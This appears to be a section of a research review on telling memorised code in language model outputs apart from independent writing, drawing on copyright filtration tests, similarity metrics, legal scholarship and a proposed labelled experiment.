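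The author test is only an indirect guide to copying, since one person can write two programs without copying either. The contrast may also be exaggerated because only the first test crossed programming languages. *GraftyVul* (2026) reports that embeddings of raw code group programs mainly by language and syntax, which would make it harder to find programs that solve the same problem in another language.

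Comparing copied and independent solutions to the same task is more relevant. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (Ebrahim and Joy, 2026) uses two collections of Java programs. ConPlag has 251 copied and 660 independent pairs from coding contests, and is available both in full and with standard template code removed by hand. IRPlag has 365 copied and 95 independent pairs from introductory exercises. The table gives the AUC for telling copied pairs from independent ones.

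| Measure | ConPlag, full | ConPlag, no templates | IRPlag |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| CodeBLEU, subtrees only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| CodeBLEU, data flow only | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| TSED | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| JPlag | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

CodeBERTScore compares the vectors of individual tokens instead of giving each program a single vector. It scored both copied and independent pairs above 0.99, so their scores barely differed. It also cuts programs off after 512 tokens, but this can't explain its poor result on IRPlag, where every program was shorter. CodeBERTScore uses an older model. Newer embeddings might do better, but Ebrahim and Joy did not test any.

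Removing the templates by hand raised JPlag's AUC from 0.78 to 0.93. With the templates removed, BLEU scored 0.77 and CrystalBLEU, which also filters out frequent n-grams, scored 0.89. These tests check whether one program was copied from the other, which CrystalBLEU's original tests did not. Filtering frequent n-grams made almost no difference on IRPlag, perhaps because short solutions to simple exercises contain little that is distinctive.

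The evidence has weaknesses. ConPlag used plagiarism detectors, including JPlag, to select pairs for hand labelling, which may favour JPlag. The copied programs also came from people, who may rewrite code differently from a model.

### Where embeddings are useful

The strongest argument for embeddings is that they scale to large training sets. A researcher can calculate a vector once for every function and then search millions of them quickly. Running a million functions for two minutes each would take almost four years of agent time, and a judge can't read every pair. If nobody knows which training function an output might come from, an embedding search can produce a short list for closer study. The provenance system does this by retrieving 100 candidates.

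Embeddings can also stay similar when code is rewritten. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite short programs without changing their behaviour, and checked each version with 100 tests. With Qwen3-8B, the average similarity to the originals was at least 0.91 for every type of change, even after the heaviest rewrites. With UniXcoder, an older model, it fell to 0.55 when the rewrite added code that had no effect.

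This tolerance has limits. *Auto-SPT* (2025) found that combining many kinds of rewriting could defeat even recent embedding models. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) reported that changing constants lowered CodeBERT's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches, by 25 percentage points on one dataset. Detectors that use trees or graphs of the code lost 20 and 14 points.

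A candidate search can use a loose threshold because later checks will remove the false matches. But in the comparison with execution, embeddings found only 55% to 61% of the equivalent functions even at a false-positive rate of 10%, about the same as text measures. Searching with both embeddings and shared n-grams may find more, since the two methods do not always miss the same functions.

### Secret logic and copyright law

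Copyright does not protect a program's purpose, its efficient methods or the facts it contains. A test that followed the legal filter closely would therefore discard much of what Meeus and colleagues count as memorisation.

Their example of a function with fixed commission rates for three Bulgarian cities shows the conflict. A judge would probably filter out the rates as facts and the method of looking them up as ordinary practice. But the rates are the most damaging part of the leak for a company that wants to keep them secret. They are also the best evidence of where the function came from, just as Gates's constants were.

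Trade-secret law is closer to the study's concern, because the researchers selected functions whose logic an owner would expect to keep confidential. But the functions came from public code, so they are only proxies for secret ones. The functionally memorised Python functions also had many near-duplicates in meaning, while a company's private rule may appear in only one file. A model trained on that file might be much less likely to reproduce the rule, but the study did not test this.

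## Attempts to formalise or automate the legal filter

Walker left filtering to judges and expert witnesses, who can disagree and can't examine thousands of outputs. Researchers have since proposed formulas and programs for parts of the filtering, but none described here is a validated automatic version of the court test for code. CrystalBLEU filters code automatically, but only by frequency.

### Measuring how much the original helps

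Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, measure similarity by how much easier it is to describe the later work with the original at hand. A description here is a computer program that prints the later work. In a lawsuit, the owner would submit the cheapest program she can write that may read the original. The defendant would submit the cheapest one he can write without the original's protected parts. The cost of a program is

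cost = length in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs)

and the measure, derivation similarity, is

derivation similarity = cost without the original − cost with the original

A result near zero means the original hardly helps in writing the new work. For an outright copy, the result is close to the full effort of writing the work without the original.

The method filters out the unprotected parts of both works by placing them in a "background", which both programs may read freely. The background also contains other relevant material, such as public-domain programs. An element in the background adds almost nothing to the difference, because the defendant's program can copy it too.

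Suppose someone copies `load_prices` exactly. The table shows how many bits a program that can't read the original might need to encode each part of the copy. The figures are invented, except the one for the part number, which needs about 26 bits because two letters and five digits have 67.6 million possible values.

| Part of the function | Empty background | Standard parts in background | Standard parts and facts in background |
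|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, dictionary and other ordinary code | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax multiplier | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Part number | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| "ask Doreen" | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 252 | 46 | 20 |

A program that can read the original needs only a short instruction to copy it. If the other program's copying instructions are about equally long, the two lengths cancel out, and the totals are the derivation similarities. A judge would probably choose the last column, because copyright does not protect facts. Someone tracing the function's origin would prefer the 46 bits, which include the part number. The formula does not determine which figure to use. Scheffler and colleagues require the parties to agree on the background before the calculation, and they rely on courts to identify what is unprotected. Their formula therefore replaces Walker's comparison step but not the filtering.

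Counting running time prevents a program from saving bits by searching for the part number instead of containing it. Suppose a public file contains a hash of the number. A short program could try every possible number until one produced the same hash, but 67.6 million attempts would add at least 26 bits to its total, as many as writing the number out would add.

The definition also offers answers to two questions that Walker left open. The first is how many practical options an element needs to escape merger. The definition sets no sharp boundary, since a choice between two equally likely options adds one bit and a choice among four adds two. The second is how to treat an unusual arrangement of ordinary pieces. Under the definition, the arrangement can add bits even if the pieces do not. Free access to a dictionary hardly shortens a program that prints a novel, because the program still has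 to specify which word comes next. Similarly, the order of the twelve inputs in *Compulife* could add up to 29 bits even if every input were in the background.

Scheffler and colleagues applied the definition to six court cases, including *Altai*, and reached the courts' result each time. This is weak support because the owner lost on the disputed point in all six, so the cases don't show that the measure would detect infringement. For *Altai*, they inferred a similarity of about zero from the court's finding that every part of the rewritten OSCAR was either unprotected or unlike ADAPTER, without writing the competing programs and measuring them.

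The method also has practical problems. No algorithm can find the optimal program in every case, so the result depends on how well each side writes its own. A party could also hide the disputed work in the background by splitting it into pieces that look random. The most serious weakness for evidence of origin is the treatment of *Feist*. Scheffler and colleagues put the four fictitious telephone listings in the background because most courts treat such entries as unprotected facts. This would exclude the clearest sign of copying in the case.

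### Using a model to measure what is generic

*Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) proposes using generative models to help with filtration by measuring how generic an element is. The method relies on the models' tendency to reproduce whatever was common in their training data. The measurement is meant as evidence for a court rather than a final answer.

Researchers trained an image model on 10,000 pictures, each containing two or ten circles. In 1,000 new pictures, the model sometimes drew other numbers of circles but favoured two and ten. The researchers also covered the apple in René Magritte's painting *The Son of Man* and had Stable Diffusion fill the gap. It drew a man's face, which is far more common in pictures than an apple in that position. Given the words "put words in someone's", the language model GPT-2 predicted "mouth" with a probability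 of 0.74. Similarly, a code model would probably rate `with open(path) as f:` as generic and `KX-31499` as original.

These demonstrations illustrate the idea but don't test it against court rulings. In one of them, GPT-2 gave "yourself" a higher probability (0.37) than "ear" after "play it by". "Play it by ear" is a common idiom, so a low probability is not reliable evidence that wording is original.

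A high probability, like a high file count, is ambiguous because it can reflect either independent writing or many copies of one function. A model that can reproduce the fast inverse square root from Quake gives the constant `0x5f3759df` a probability close to 1, so a filter that used the same model to decide what is generic would remove the constant. The method is therefore circular as a test for memorisation, because it would discard more of the evidence as the model memorised more code.

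This error is especially likely with well-known works. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) reports a significant correlation between a work's popularity and how much of it language models repeat word for word.

Hacohen and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They assume that the training data accurately reflects the culture, and say that developers might need to remove duplicates and pirated material. This is difficult for code because partial copies are so common. They also argue that memorising generic material is probably lawful, which may be right but does not help establish where a function came from.

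Some of the same researchers later stressed that a familiar work isn't necessarily generic. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) says that popularity alone does not end protection, since a distinctive fictional character can stay protected however well people know it. A model's probabilities can't distinguish familiar code from generic code. A second model trained on neither the disputed code nor its copies would give a fairer measure of what is generic.

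### CopyJudge and generated images

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, automated all three of Walker's steps for images. Their system uses several instances of GPT-4o, a model that accepts both pictures and text:

1. The first instance describes the composition, themes, colours and textures of the two images.
2. A second instance removes elements that copyright probably does not protect, such as common patterns and public-domain material.
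3. Three more instances compare what remains. Each gives a similarity score, a confidence level and a reason, then reads the others' answers and may change its own. This continues for up to five rounds.
4. A final instance combines the answers into one score, and a score above a set threshold counts as infringement.

The instances that compare and decide also receive examples of image pairs with human scores.

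The main test used 4,000 image pairs from D-Rep, a collection in which people had rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5. Liu, Shi and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or more as infringement. They also tested ten cartoon characters and ten artworks, for which they chose 60 generated images as infringing and 60 as non-infringing. The table compares their system with PDF-Emb, an embedding method that its developers had trained on 36,000 pairs from D-Rep.

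| Test | CopyJudge, accuracy | CopyJudge, F1 | PDF-Emb, accuracy | PDF-Emb, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Rep | 75.7% | 0.51 | 79.9% | 0.57 |
| Cartoon characters | 91.7% | 0.91 | 61.7% | 0.72 |
| Artworks | 93.3% | 0.93 | 81.7% | 0.81 |

CopyJudge's accuracy on D-Rep overstates how well it detects infringement. The scores of the weakest methods in the study imply that about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 73% of the time. CopyJudge's accuracy and F1 score together imply that it found roughly 47% of the infringing pairs and wrongly flagged about 14% of the others.

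These tests are also poor evidence about filtering. The D-Rep ratings measure overall similarity, not similarity in protected elements. Most of the ten artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Birth of Venus*, are out of copyright. A filter that followed the law would remove everything in those works, but in the study, flagging a close imitation counts as correct.

A separate experiment on 200 D-Rep pairs tested the first two steps alone. Adding them to a single GPT-4o judge raised its accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5% and its F1 score from 0.42 to 0.45. The gain in F1 was about as large as the variation between runs. Showing the judge human-scored examples, instead of adding the two steps, raised F1 to 0.48.

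CopyJudge's written reasons do not always match its scores. It gave two pictures of colourful streets a high similarity score of 4, even though its explanation mentioned that the scene was common, which made infringement less likely. People gave the same pair a 1.

Developers could use the same steps for code, but the filter would need information that the code doesn't contain. A model can often recognise a common visual motif from the picture alone, but to judge whether a programmer had to use a certain memory address or column name, it would need information about the circuit board or data file. The model may also have memorised the function it is judging and wrongly classify it as standard practice. To check such a system, researchers would need pairs of programs in which experts had marked the standard elements, because most people can't read code. Speed is another obstacle. The image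 system took about 89 seconds per pair, so a million comparisons, run one after another, would take almost three years.

### Whether a memorised work is a copy

The formula and the image system are both meant to help decide infringement, but legal scholars and computer scientists disagree about how memorisation relates to infringement. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They conclude that the model is then itself a copy under copyright law, even if nobody ever prompts it for the text. They take no position on how courts should decide the pending lawsuits.

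Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is not a neutral tool, because training makes it better at producing some texts than others. They were responding to the view that copying happens only when a user writes a suitable prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen had illustrated this view by joking that a toothpick contains the *New York Times* for anyone who measures it in the right way and translates the result.

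Haviv and colleagues reply that extraction shows the presence of information, which is not the same as a copy. They compare the model to an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has. The file holds all the information in the document, but arguably it isn't a copy. They also point out that extraction takes deliberate effort and prior knowledge, such as the opening of the passage. They would rather assess a model's outputs, with four questions:

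1. Is the output substantially similar to protected expression?
2. Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
3. Does the similarity persist across diverse prompts?
4. Would similar outputs arise without access to the original work?

The first question requires a legal filter. The fourth is about origin, and experiments with reference models and matched controls can help answer it without anyone having to decide what copyright protects. The third matters less for memorisation, because a random access key is strong evidence even if only one prompt produces it.

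Matched controls also answer part of the objection about prior knowledge, because the prompts for unseen passages reveal as much as those for seen ones. The comparison with an encrypted file becomes weaker as extraction becomes easier. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) reports that he and his colleagues extracted an entire *Harry Potter* book of more than 300 pages from Llama 3.1 70B, nearly word for word. Whether such a model counts as a copy is still a legal question that experiments cannot settle.

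Courts have reached different answers on whether an AI model contains a copy of a work it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures. US courts had not yet faced the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). They expect US courts to find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract, although they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits.

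Their prediction is narrower than the position Cooper took with Grimmelmann. If they are right, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised would matter less than the much smaller share likely to come out within 100,000 attempts. A court might not consider extraction straightforward even within that limit.

### Measurements as evidence in court

Memorisation studies often report an average rate for a whole dataset, whereas a lawsuit usually concerns particular works. Cooper made this point in a July 2025 talk, *What Copyright Can Learn from Memorization Measurements of Language Models*, which shares its title with a later paper by Lemley, Cooper and colleagues (2026). In the experiments Cooper described, even the largest models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised a few, such as *1984*, almost entirely. Similarly, a code model with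 a low average rate could still have memorised a particular library.

The usual measures also treat facts and creative wording alike, as Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*. They doubt that anyone can define substantial similarity precisely enough for an algorithm. They would have courts examine how the developers trained the model, including whether the developers repeated some of the data and whether this substantially increased memorisation. This approach avoids filtering outputs, but it can't show where a particular output came from.

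Litigants are already encountering weak measurements. People preparing lawsuits asked Cooper about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. For each excerpt of a book, its researchers gave the model a detailed summary and collected 100 outputs. They counted every run of at least five words that an output shared with any part of the book. A book with 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 outputs, totalling about 100 times the book's length.

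With so much text, many short matches could be coincidences, and the summaries could lead the model towards the original wording. The researchers removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but they did not repeat the procedure on books outside the models' training data. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, of hundreds of words, as real extraction. His objection leaves the total amount of memorisation unknown but does not show that it is small. In code, a five-token minimum would be even less informative, because Gabel and Su found that much of a typical project also appears elsewhere in runs of six tokens.

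### Filtering programs written with AI

Even a perfect filter for finished code could not do everything courts now need. US courts and regulators increasingly hold that copyright does not cover AI-generated material, although it may cover a human author's additions or arrangement. *Copyright Litigation After Generative AI* (Noti-Victor, 2026) argues that this changes filtration from a question about what a work contains to one about how it was made. A judge can recognise a fact or a standard technique by examining the program, but AI-generated code often looks the same as human code.

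Suppose a code model wrote all of `load_prices` except the comment about Doreen. To filter the function correctly, a judge would need the prompts, the model's outputs and a record of the programmer's edits. Noti-Victor expects the need for this evidence to make lawsuits much more expensive and early dismissals almost impossible. He proposes that owners who can't produce such records should have to show a higher degree of similarity, and suggests that the Copyright Office could store the records.

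A memorisation test does not need this part of the filter. A model's reproduction of the line about part `KX-31499` is equally good evidence of memorisation whether a person or another model wrote the line.

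## Adapting the legal filter to a memorisation test

Walker's filter removes the parts of a program that copyright does not protect. A filter for memorisation should instead remove the parts that a programmer who had never seen the original would probably write anyway. The two filters remove much of the same code, such as a routine way of opening a file, but they treat public-domain code, facts and unusual constants differently. The adapted test below is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried on a code model yet.

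### What becomes of each legal filter

Courts remove an efficient design if efficiency leaves only one or two practical options. A memorisation test should instead filter code by the share of independent programmers who would write the same thing. Both filters remove the usual code for searching a sorted list. But suppose a programmer discovers an obscure shortcut that makes a route planner ten times faster than any other method. A judge might remove the shortcut under merger, because competitors need it to keep up. A memorisation test should keep it, because few programmers would find it on their own. The test should remove clumsy code that most programmers write out of habit, even though efficiency doesn't require it.

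An outside constraint explains a match only if the writer knew about it. A judge would probably filter out the column name `part_no_old`, but a model that never saw the price file can't have been following that constraint. The adapted rule removes a constrained element if the prompt reveals the constraint or if many unrelated programs contain the element, as with a memory address from a circuit board's published manual. It also removes anything the prompt supplies directly, such as `path` and `region`.

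In a memorisation test, standard practice can be measured as a frequency. Android's database library, for example, lets programmers decide what happens when an app's database changes version. In *MARBLE*, Nam, Horvath and colleagues (2019) built a tool that searches Java code for boilerplate, and found that 40 of 68 files (59%) handled this event by deleting the old tables and creating new ones, although the library did not require it. A court would need an expert to say that this choice is standard, but a researcher can use the percentage directly.

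The researcher still has to choose a cut-off for how common an element must be before the filter removes it. If a model that has memorised a function always reproduces a certain element, and 59% of independent programs contain it, a match multiplies the odds of memorisation by 1/0.59, or about 1.7. If only 5% contain it, a match multiplies them by 20. Nam and colleagues ignored patterns that appeared in fewer than 5% of the methods using a library. That threshold is sensible for finding boilerplate candidates, but a filter that removed everything above 5% would discard useful evidence. With a cut-off of 50%, no single discarded element could have more than doubled the odds. The researcher should count only programs for the same task, after removing copies.

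A memorisation test should not include the public-domain filter. A model can memorise a function whether or not anyone owns it, and putting code in the public domain doesn't make other programmers more likely to write it independently. A researcher may still remove a public-domain routine because many people write it for themselves.

Courts also filter out facts, and they can treat a shared error as proof of copying without giving the error copyright protection. A memorisation test should keep unusual facts, errors and arbitrary constants, and give them more weight than ordinary lines. A matching constant that one independent program in 1,000 would contain is about as strong evidence as ten separate matching choices between two equally likely options. But common errors should count for less. Many programmers write loops that stop one item too early, so sharing that mistake is weak evidence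 of where the code came from.

### A procedure for the filtered test

1. **Choose the levels.** Two of Ebel's six levels are no use here, because the prompt usually gives away the main purpose and the object code only repeats the source code. For a single function, a researcher might use the individual lines and the order of the steps. The order counts as an element in its own right, as Brasher required for Compulife's sequence of inputs.
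2. **Label the original before any model produces output.** Each element is either something the prompt supplies, something the language or an interface forces, something common, or something distinctive. Only the distinctive elements go into the residue.
3. **Have two people label separately.** They record how often they agree, and then settle their differences.
4. **Compare the output with the residue.** The researcher decides beforehand what counts as a match, for example whether a line with a renamed variable does.
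5. **Score independent versions in the same way.** The best ones are completions of the same prompt by reference models. Programs by people are a second choice, because models may share habits that people lack.
6. **Report the raw and filtered scores together,** with a list of the distinctive elements that matched.

The order of these steps matters because the false-positive guarantee that Cooper and colleagues prove holds only if researchers fix the whole scoring procedure without looking at the scores. Labellers who had seen the output could easily decide that the lines it shares with the original are the distinctive ones. Meeus and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested behaviour, telling the agent to design the test inputs without looking at either model's version of the function.

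Labellers will often want to consult independent programs for the same task, but the researcher needs a separate set as controls for calibration in step 5. If labellers mark a line as common because a control program contains it, that program can no longer match the line in the residue. Its filtered score will be too low, and the test will flag too many innocent outputs.

Each task also needs several controls, since a baseline from a single control can shift just because its author wrote more code. When Moumoula and colleagues expanded their control for the face-swapping program, the proportion of the original's individual facts found in the control rose from 33.2% to 44.0%.

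### An invented example

In an invented example, a model completes a 40-line function. The labellers have marked 24 of the lines as standard, which leaves a residue of 16. The control is an independent version of the same function.

| | Standard lines matched (of 24) | Residue matched (of 16) | Raw score | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 22 | 6 | 70% | 37.5% |
| Independent control | 22 | 2 | 60% | 12.5% |
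| Gap | 0 | 4 | 10 points | 25 points |

Filtering widens the gap from 10 to 25 points, but only because the researcher divides the same four lines by 16 instead of 40. If every control matched exactly 22 standard lines, filtering would add nothing, because the raw and filtered scores would rank all the programs in the same order.

Filtering helps when controls differ in how many standard lines they match. A second control, written by a programmer with very conventional habits, might match all 24 standard lines and 4 lines of the residue. Its raw score would be 70%, the same as the model's output, but its filtered score would be 25%, below the output's 37.5%.

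Even the wider gap is weak evidence by itself. The output and the first control together have eight residue matches. If chance alone decided how those eight were divided, the output would get six or more about 11% of the time. The same calculation for the raw score gives about 24%. Real lines don't match independently, so both figures are probably too low.

The content of the six matching lines can matter more than how many lines match. If one of them contains an arbitrary part number like `KX-31499`, that line is probably stronger evidence of memorisation than the other five.

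### A public-domain function copied whole

In another invented case, an employee of a US government agency writes a 30-line function that corrects river-level readings. The function contains six coefficients from the agency's own measurements and an error message that tells the user to ring extension 4417. It is in the public domain, and no other program resembles it closely. A model reproduces all 30 lines.

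The unmodified legal filter removes every line, so nothing remains to compare. A researcher who scored this as zero would report no memorisation where it is obvious. With the adapted filter, the labellers might remove 18 standard lines and keep 12, including the coefficients and the error message, and the output would match all 12. If either filter leaves nothing to compare, a researcher should report the case as untestable instead of giving it a score.

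Old public-domain works can also lack suitable controls. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in the training data of language models and can't be compared with new stories by Arthur Conan Doyle. They suggest using looser controls, such as other mysteries, and saying so in the results. Controls may be easier to find for code, since the agency in the example probably still publishes new functions.

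The adapted filter can miss memorised code, because models memorise standard code too. In *Data Hound*, Minkov used a modified version of Nam and colleagues' tool to mark boilerplate in Java files, then took 80-token snippets from methods that contained some. Given the first 64 tokens, the model Mellum-4B reproduced the last 16 exactly for 23.9% of the snippets. Minkov checked 50 of these completions against an index of The Stack, part of the model's training data, and found the exact text of 13. He concludes that models partly memorise boilerplate. The test covers only 16 tokens, and he did not run it on methods without boilerplate, so predictability may explain many of the matches. But a filter that removes boilerplate will discard any that were memorised. Comparing the raw score with that of a reference model can still reveal some of these.

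### How far people agree on what is standard

Labelling code as standard takes judgement, and Nam and colleagues provide the most direct data on how often people agree. Their tool proposed 59 pieces of possible boilerplate from 13 Java libraries, and two of the researchers independently labelled each piece. They agreed on 77% of the pieces before discussing the rest, and eventually accepted 33 as boilerplate.

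Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each person had accepted 33 of the 59 from the start, they would have agreed on about 51% by chance, so kappa would be about (0.77 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.53, which is only moderate agreement. The two were judging whether the code made a library harder to use, so agreement on how many programmers would write it could be higher or lower.

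Disagreement is also common in related work. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) reports that several people labelled each of 9,533 methods in a large benchmark of similar code, and they disagreed on 14.5% of them. Only one person judged each of another 68,400 methods, 88% of the total, so agreement on those can't be measured.

Judging origin directly may be harder still. In *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018) examined 2,289 matches between 111 Java projects and answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They sorted the matches by hand, with separate classes for boilerplate and accidental similarity, and found strong evidence of copying from a particular project to the site in only 153 cases. Labellers in a memorisation test should therefore estimate only how common an element is,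 leaving the output's origin to be determined by comparison with controls.

Kappa can be low even when labellers agree on nearly everything, if one label is much more common than the other. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), labellers agreed on 95% of cases on average, but kappa suggested only moderate agreement. The study recommends also reporting the percentage and a measure that is less affected by imbalance, such as Gwet's AC1.

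In a filtered test, a low kappa may signal a real problem even when overall agreement is high. Suppose two people each mark 95 of 100 lines as standard, and give the same label to 92. Kappa is 0.16, because they agree on just one of the nine lines that at least one of them kept. Those nine lines are the candidates for the residue, so researchers should report agreement on them separately.

Wrong labels mainly make the test miss more memorised code, because they can discard good evidence or leave noise in the score. They should not favour the output over the controls, as long as the labellers finish before seeing any output and the researcher scores both the output and the controls against the same residue left after filtering. Researchers can check how much the labels matter by repeating the analysis with each labeller's labels alone.

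### Small residues and the cost of labelling

Short functions leave small residues. In `load_prices`, perhaps only the column name, the part number and the remark about Doreen would remain, so the filtered score could take only four values. Requiring that an independent programmer would be very unlikely to produce the whole residue is better than requiring a minimum number of lines, because the part number alone is stronger evidence than ten ordinary choices. If a function doesn't meet this requirement, the researcher can combine it with others from the same project or report it as untestable.

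Labelling is slow. An experienced library designer needed a little under three minutes for each of Nam and colleagues' candidates, and a doctoral student needed about five. If a function has ten elements that need a decision, two people spending four minutes each on every element would take 80 minutes of combined work. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) report in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* that an earlier study paid experienced programmers $60 an hour for labelling. At that rate, one function would cost $80 and 1,000 functions would cost $80,000.

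Researchers can label the functions once and reuse the labels for every model they test with the same prompts. They can also label only the functions with a high raw score, provided that the labellers don't see the outputs. The controls then have to meet the same score threshold, or the comparison will be unfair.

### Models as labellers

Language models could do the labelling far more cheaply than people. Ahmed and colleagues gave six models ten labelling tasks that people had already done. In one task, judging whether a variable's name suits its value, the average agreement was 0.52 between people and 0.49 between people and models, on a scale similar to kappa. They found that models agreed with people most on the tasks where the models also agreed with each other, and they propose using agreement between models to choose suitable tasks. None of the ten tasks involved separating standard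 code from distinctive code.

Agreement between models could mislead, because models trained on the same public code may all have memorised the function and mistake famous details such as `0x5f3759df` for standard practice. Careful instructions don't prevent every mistake either. The screening model that Meeus and colleagues used let the Advent of Code puzzle through, although its instructions excluded Advent of Code by name.

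One remedy is to use a labelling model that finished training before anyone published the function. Another is to use the model only to propose elements, then count how many independent programs for the same task contain each one. Researchers can also test the labelling model on newly written functions that contain arbitrary constants. If it labels those constants as distinctive but labels equally arbitrary ones in famous code as standard, its labels probably reflect familiarity with the code rather than common practice.

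### Four kinds of test compared

| | N-gram test | Embedding test | Filtered test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does the output share wording with known code? | Does the output resemble known code, usually in its task? | Does the output share elements that independent programmers seldom write? | Would a similar model have written this without training on the code? |
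| Access needed | Outputs and the code to search | The same, plus an embedding model | Outputs, the original, and independent programs for the same task | A reference model, or the means to train one |
| Cost | Low | Low to moderate, since each function needs one vector | High if people do the labelling | Low with a suitable checkpoint, very high with retraining |
| Typical false positive | Boilerplate and imports | An independent solution to the same task | A convention of the field that labellers took for distinctive | Code that the tested model writes only because it is the better programmer |
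| Typical miss | A renamed or restructured copy | A copied constant in an otherwise different function | Memorised code made up of standard parts | Code that the reference model learned from another copy |

A researcher can combine these tests. Filtering changes what counts as a match, and a reference model provides a baseline for any kind of score, so a counterfactual test can use filtered scores. An n-gram or embedding search can first find the original code.

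### An experiment to show whether filtering adds anything

The work of Cooper and colleagues raises a more basic doubt about filtering. Anything that makes code easy to predict raises the scores of both the controls and the tested code, and so raises the threshold. Properly matched controls should therefore already prevent most false positives from boilerplate. Filtering is worth doing only if it finds more memorised code at the same false-positive rate.

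Evidence on whether filtering helps is mixed. When Ebrahim and Joy compared copied programs with independent solutions to the same tasks, removing the template code by hand made JPlag much more accurate. But the distinctive facts that Moumoula and colleagues tracked added little information beyond JPlag's score. Among rewrites with more than 15% similarity to the original, 12 of 25 kept more of its individual facts than the independent control did, compared with 3 of 11 among those with less than 6% similarity. A filtered score might likewise flag mostly the outputs that a raw score already flags.

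The following experiment would test this directly:

1. Programmers write 400 new functions without help from code models, and several others solve each task independently so that labellers can count common elements. Nobody publishes any of this code.
2. Two people label every function.
3. The researchers divide the functions at random into two halves and fine-tune two copies of the same open model, one on each half. They include some functions once and others ten times, because repetition increases memorisation.
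4. Both models complete all 400 functions from the same prompts. Each function then has one completion by a model that trained on it and one by a model that did not.
5. The researchers score every completion in four ways: without a filter, with an automatic frequency filter like CrystalBLEU's, with the hand-made labels, and with a filter that removes the same number of lines at random.
6. For each kind of score, they set the threshold so that it flags 5% of the completions by models that had not trained on the function. They then count how many of the other completions it flags.

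The random filter shows whether any improvement comes from the labels or just from scoring fewer lines. A false-positive rate of 5% is 20 of the 400 control completions, but a rate of 1% is only four, so testing at 1% properly would take many more functions.

Suppose the hand-made filter flags 30 trained functions that the raw score misses, and the raw score flags 10 that the filter misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. That would be good evidence that filtering improves accuracy even with matched controls. If the automatic filter did just as well, there would be little reason to pay for labelling. If neither filter beat the raw score, matched controls alone would probably be enough for code of this kind.

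Training on a function doesn't guarantee that a model memorises it, so none of the scores would flag all the trained functions. This limits all four scores equally, so they can still be compared. A bigger concern is that fine-tuning on a few hundred functions may produce a different kind of memorisation from training on trillions of tokens. A developer could test this by adding the same functions to the data for a full training run.
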